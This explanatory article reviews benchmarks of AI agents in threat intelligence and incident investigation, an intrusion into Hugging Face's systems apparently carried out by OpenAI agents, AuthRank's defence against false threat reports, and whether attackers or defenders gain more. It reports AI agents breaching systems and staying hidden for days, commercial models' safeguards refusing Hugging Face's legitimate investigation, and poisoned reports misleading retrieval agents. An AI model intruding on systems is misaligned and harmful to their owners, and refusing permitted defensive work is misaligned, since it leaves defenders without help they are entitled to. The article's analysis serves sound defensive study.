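Chen and colleagues tested models of similar age on Microsoft's own workflow. GPT-4o, given short descriptions of articles, accepted 99% of those that experts considered worth pursuing, but 64% of the articles it accepted were not worth pursuing. When it labelled the attackers' methods using the ATT&CK catalogue, only 28% of its labels were correct, and it found fewer than a quarter of those the experts had listed. In one example, a model mistook the identification number of a code change for the fingerprint of a malicious file, so an analyst who searched the company's computers for that number would have wasted the effort.

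Microsoft's analysts nevertheless use an agent for this work, with human review and checks against outside databases. In one case, the agent found that many routers of a certain make had shipped with an administrator account that had no password, a detail the analyst had missed despite reading several articles. The checks made the extraction of technical clues more precise. The paper's text reports an improvement of 26 percentage points, but its detailed results show only 2 to 5.

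Newer models do better on a harder task. In *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), another Microsoft test, the agent reads a threat report, explores logs from a staged attack and writes a rule to detect the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.637, until Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 0.685. Attacks on cloud services were the hardest to detect, and labelling attackers' techniques was again a weak point. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did better with medium reasoning than with high reasoning, although the margins of error overlap.

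### Why one test gives 94% and another 4%

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find malicious events in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attack, and none did.

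Three months later, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reported scores above 90%. The models were newer, but the task was also much easier. The agents answered 31 specific questions about two recorded attacks on a fictional company, and received background from earlier questions for 23 of them. A question such as which computer the attackers entered first reveals that there was an attack and what to look for.

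The recordings had also been public since 2017. To test how much the models had memorized, the researchers asked them the same questions without giving them access to the logs or any other tool.

| Model | With logs and tools | Without them, with the same background |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% |

Opus 4.8 got half the points even without the background, so its first place is weak evidence of its skill as an investigator. Fable 5's result is more impressive because most of its points depended on evidence it found during the test.

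*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern in older work. GPT-4o beat human experts on structured questions, but no model in CyberThreat-Eval was good enough at identifying who was behind a complex attack. The survey concludes that the design of a test determines its result. It also calls the models' sorting of articles adequate, but this seems too favorable because most of the articles they accepted were irrelevant.

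On this evidence, an agent can save an analyst a lot of reading and answer well-posed questions about an incident, but a company should not yet rely on an unsupervised agent to detect incidents.

### Hugging Face investigates an AI attacker

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate a breach of its systems by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models were already sorting its security alerts, and a link between several of them revealed the breach. The company then had other agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. These agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

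Detection was slower than the investigation. An agent had been in Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before it carried out most of its hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes, any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this intrusion did not.

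Hugging Face could tell that an AI system was responsible, but the analysis did not identify whose it was. OpenAI named its own models five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Outsiders can examine this case far better than the SQLite one because Hugging Face followed up with a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026), though the estimate of time saved is still Hugging Face's own.

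Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but the vendors' safeguards blocked its requests. An investigator has to show the model real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Running it there also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log from reaching another company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

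### When the intelligence is false

An agent that reads threat reports can treat a false one as true, just as a shopping agent can treat an invented brand as real. An attacker might publish a false report to blame the wrong country for an attack or present a malicious website as harmless. Filters for odd wording help little, because attackers can copy the style of real reports, and real reports of new threats can also look unfamiliar.

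Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, propose judging a report by its source and by how much other documents support it. They adapt PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages by the links they receive. Security reports rarely cite each other, so a language model compares pairs of documents and creates a link when the later one seems to continue the earlier one. The link's weight, from 0 to 1, depends on how closely their claims match. The basic score is then:

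authority(*d*) = 0.15/*n* + 0.85 × the sum, over every document *c* that links to *d*, of share(*c*, *d*) × authority(*c*)

Here *n* is the number of documents, and share(*c*, *d*) is the fraction of *c*'s total link weight that goes to *d*. If half the link weight of a report with an authority of 0.2 goes to *d*, the report adds 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.085 to *d*'s authority. Support from an authoritative document therefore counts for more. The system also lowers the scores of old documents and considers the author's earlier work. It first finds the documents most relevant to a question, then keeps those with the highest authority.

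In most cases, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% on a standard set of general questions, each with one to five false documents. The researchers also tried five questions about known hacking groups, with ten false passages for each. The model answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false passages. In another trial, a fake blog post described an attacker's website as trustworthy. The model called the site harmless without AuthRank, but with AuthRank it answered that it did not know. The second answer is better, though an analyst would still have to investigate the site.

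Five questions and about 300 passages are enough to illustrate the idea but not to measure how well it works. The researchers also assume that the attacker does not know about the authority scores or try to manipulate them. Wikipedia, one of the user-generated sites in the WARP study, was the top source for two of the four correct answers. An attacker could also create false authors or documents that support each other, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Attackers who adapted to their target defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, so AuthRank needs testing against such attackers before anyone relies on it.

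The method also puts genuine news at a disadvantage, because the first report of a new attack has no other documents to support it and gets a low score unless its author already has a good one. Google's reputation would have raised the score of its SQLite warning, but an unknown researcher with the same discovery would not have had that help. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often their system gives true reports low scores. The heat-pump maker would be safer treating a low score as a reason to ask an analyst than as a reason to discard the report.

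### Who gains more?

Walker argues that AI can give the advantage back to defenders. The SQLite case shows how a program's maintainers can search it for flaws before attackers do, and a single repair then protects everyone who installs it. They can also check a suspected flaw by testing the program, so a false alarm need not take much time.

But the repair has to reach the people who use the software. Debian's *CVE-2025-6965* lists corrected packages for its current Linux versions. *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) from BellSoft, another software supplier, notes that SQLite's repair did not fit an old version because too much had changed. Siemens was still updating its list of affected industrial products in October 2026, more than 15 months after the repair. Meanwhile, a published repair shows attackers what was wrong. If agents help find flaws faster but companies install updates no faster, attackers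 have more unrepaired flaws to exploit.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that AI's ability at hacking tasks was doubling about every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking*. Defenders can use the same models, but they can't replace a factory's equipment every few months to keep up.

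Extra computing power may also favour attackers. Kassianik and colleagues compared results at $0.80 per task with results at the full budget, usually $2.10. The larger budget raised Opus 4.8's score on hacking exercises from 55.6% to 74.4%, but its score on investigations only from 91.3% to 93.9%. However, Opus had little room to improve on investigations, and GPT-5.5 gained more in defence than in attack. It is clearer that careful searching matters more in an investigation than the number of tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash made about seven times as many calls as Opus and scored 21 percentage points lower.

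In the tests, Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking exercises but had refusals in only 5 of 93 investigations, so its safeguards usually distinguished between the two. Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models, however, suggests that safeguards burden defenders while attackers use whatever models they like. Its log probably contained more alarming material than the investigations in the tests. Vetted access should help in such cases, but only if a company has arranged it before the attack.

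False alarms are the defenders' hardest disadvantage to overcome. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 events a day at the heat-pump maker, five of them malicious. It catches all five but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, which adds about 100 false alarms. At ten minutes each, the 105 alerts would take an analyst more than 17 hours, and over 95% of them would be false. Attackers can tolerate far more mistakes from an agent. For example, when Claude invented credentials during the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers could find out by trying them.

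Defenders therefore seem to gain most when they control the code and can update it quickly, as SQLite's developers and Google can. Attackers gain most against organisations with old equipment and few staff. A faster way to install updates may help these organisations more than an agent that finds more flaws.
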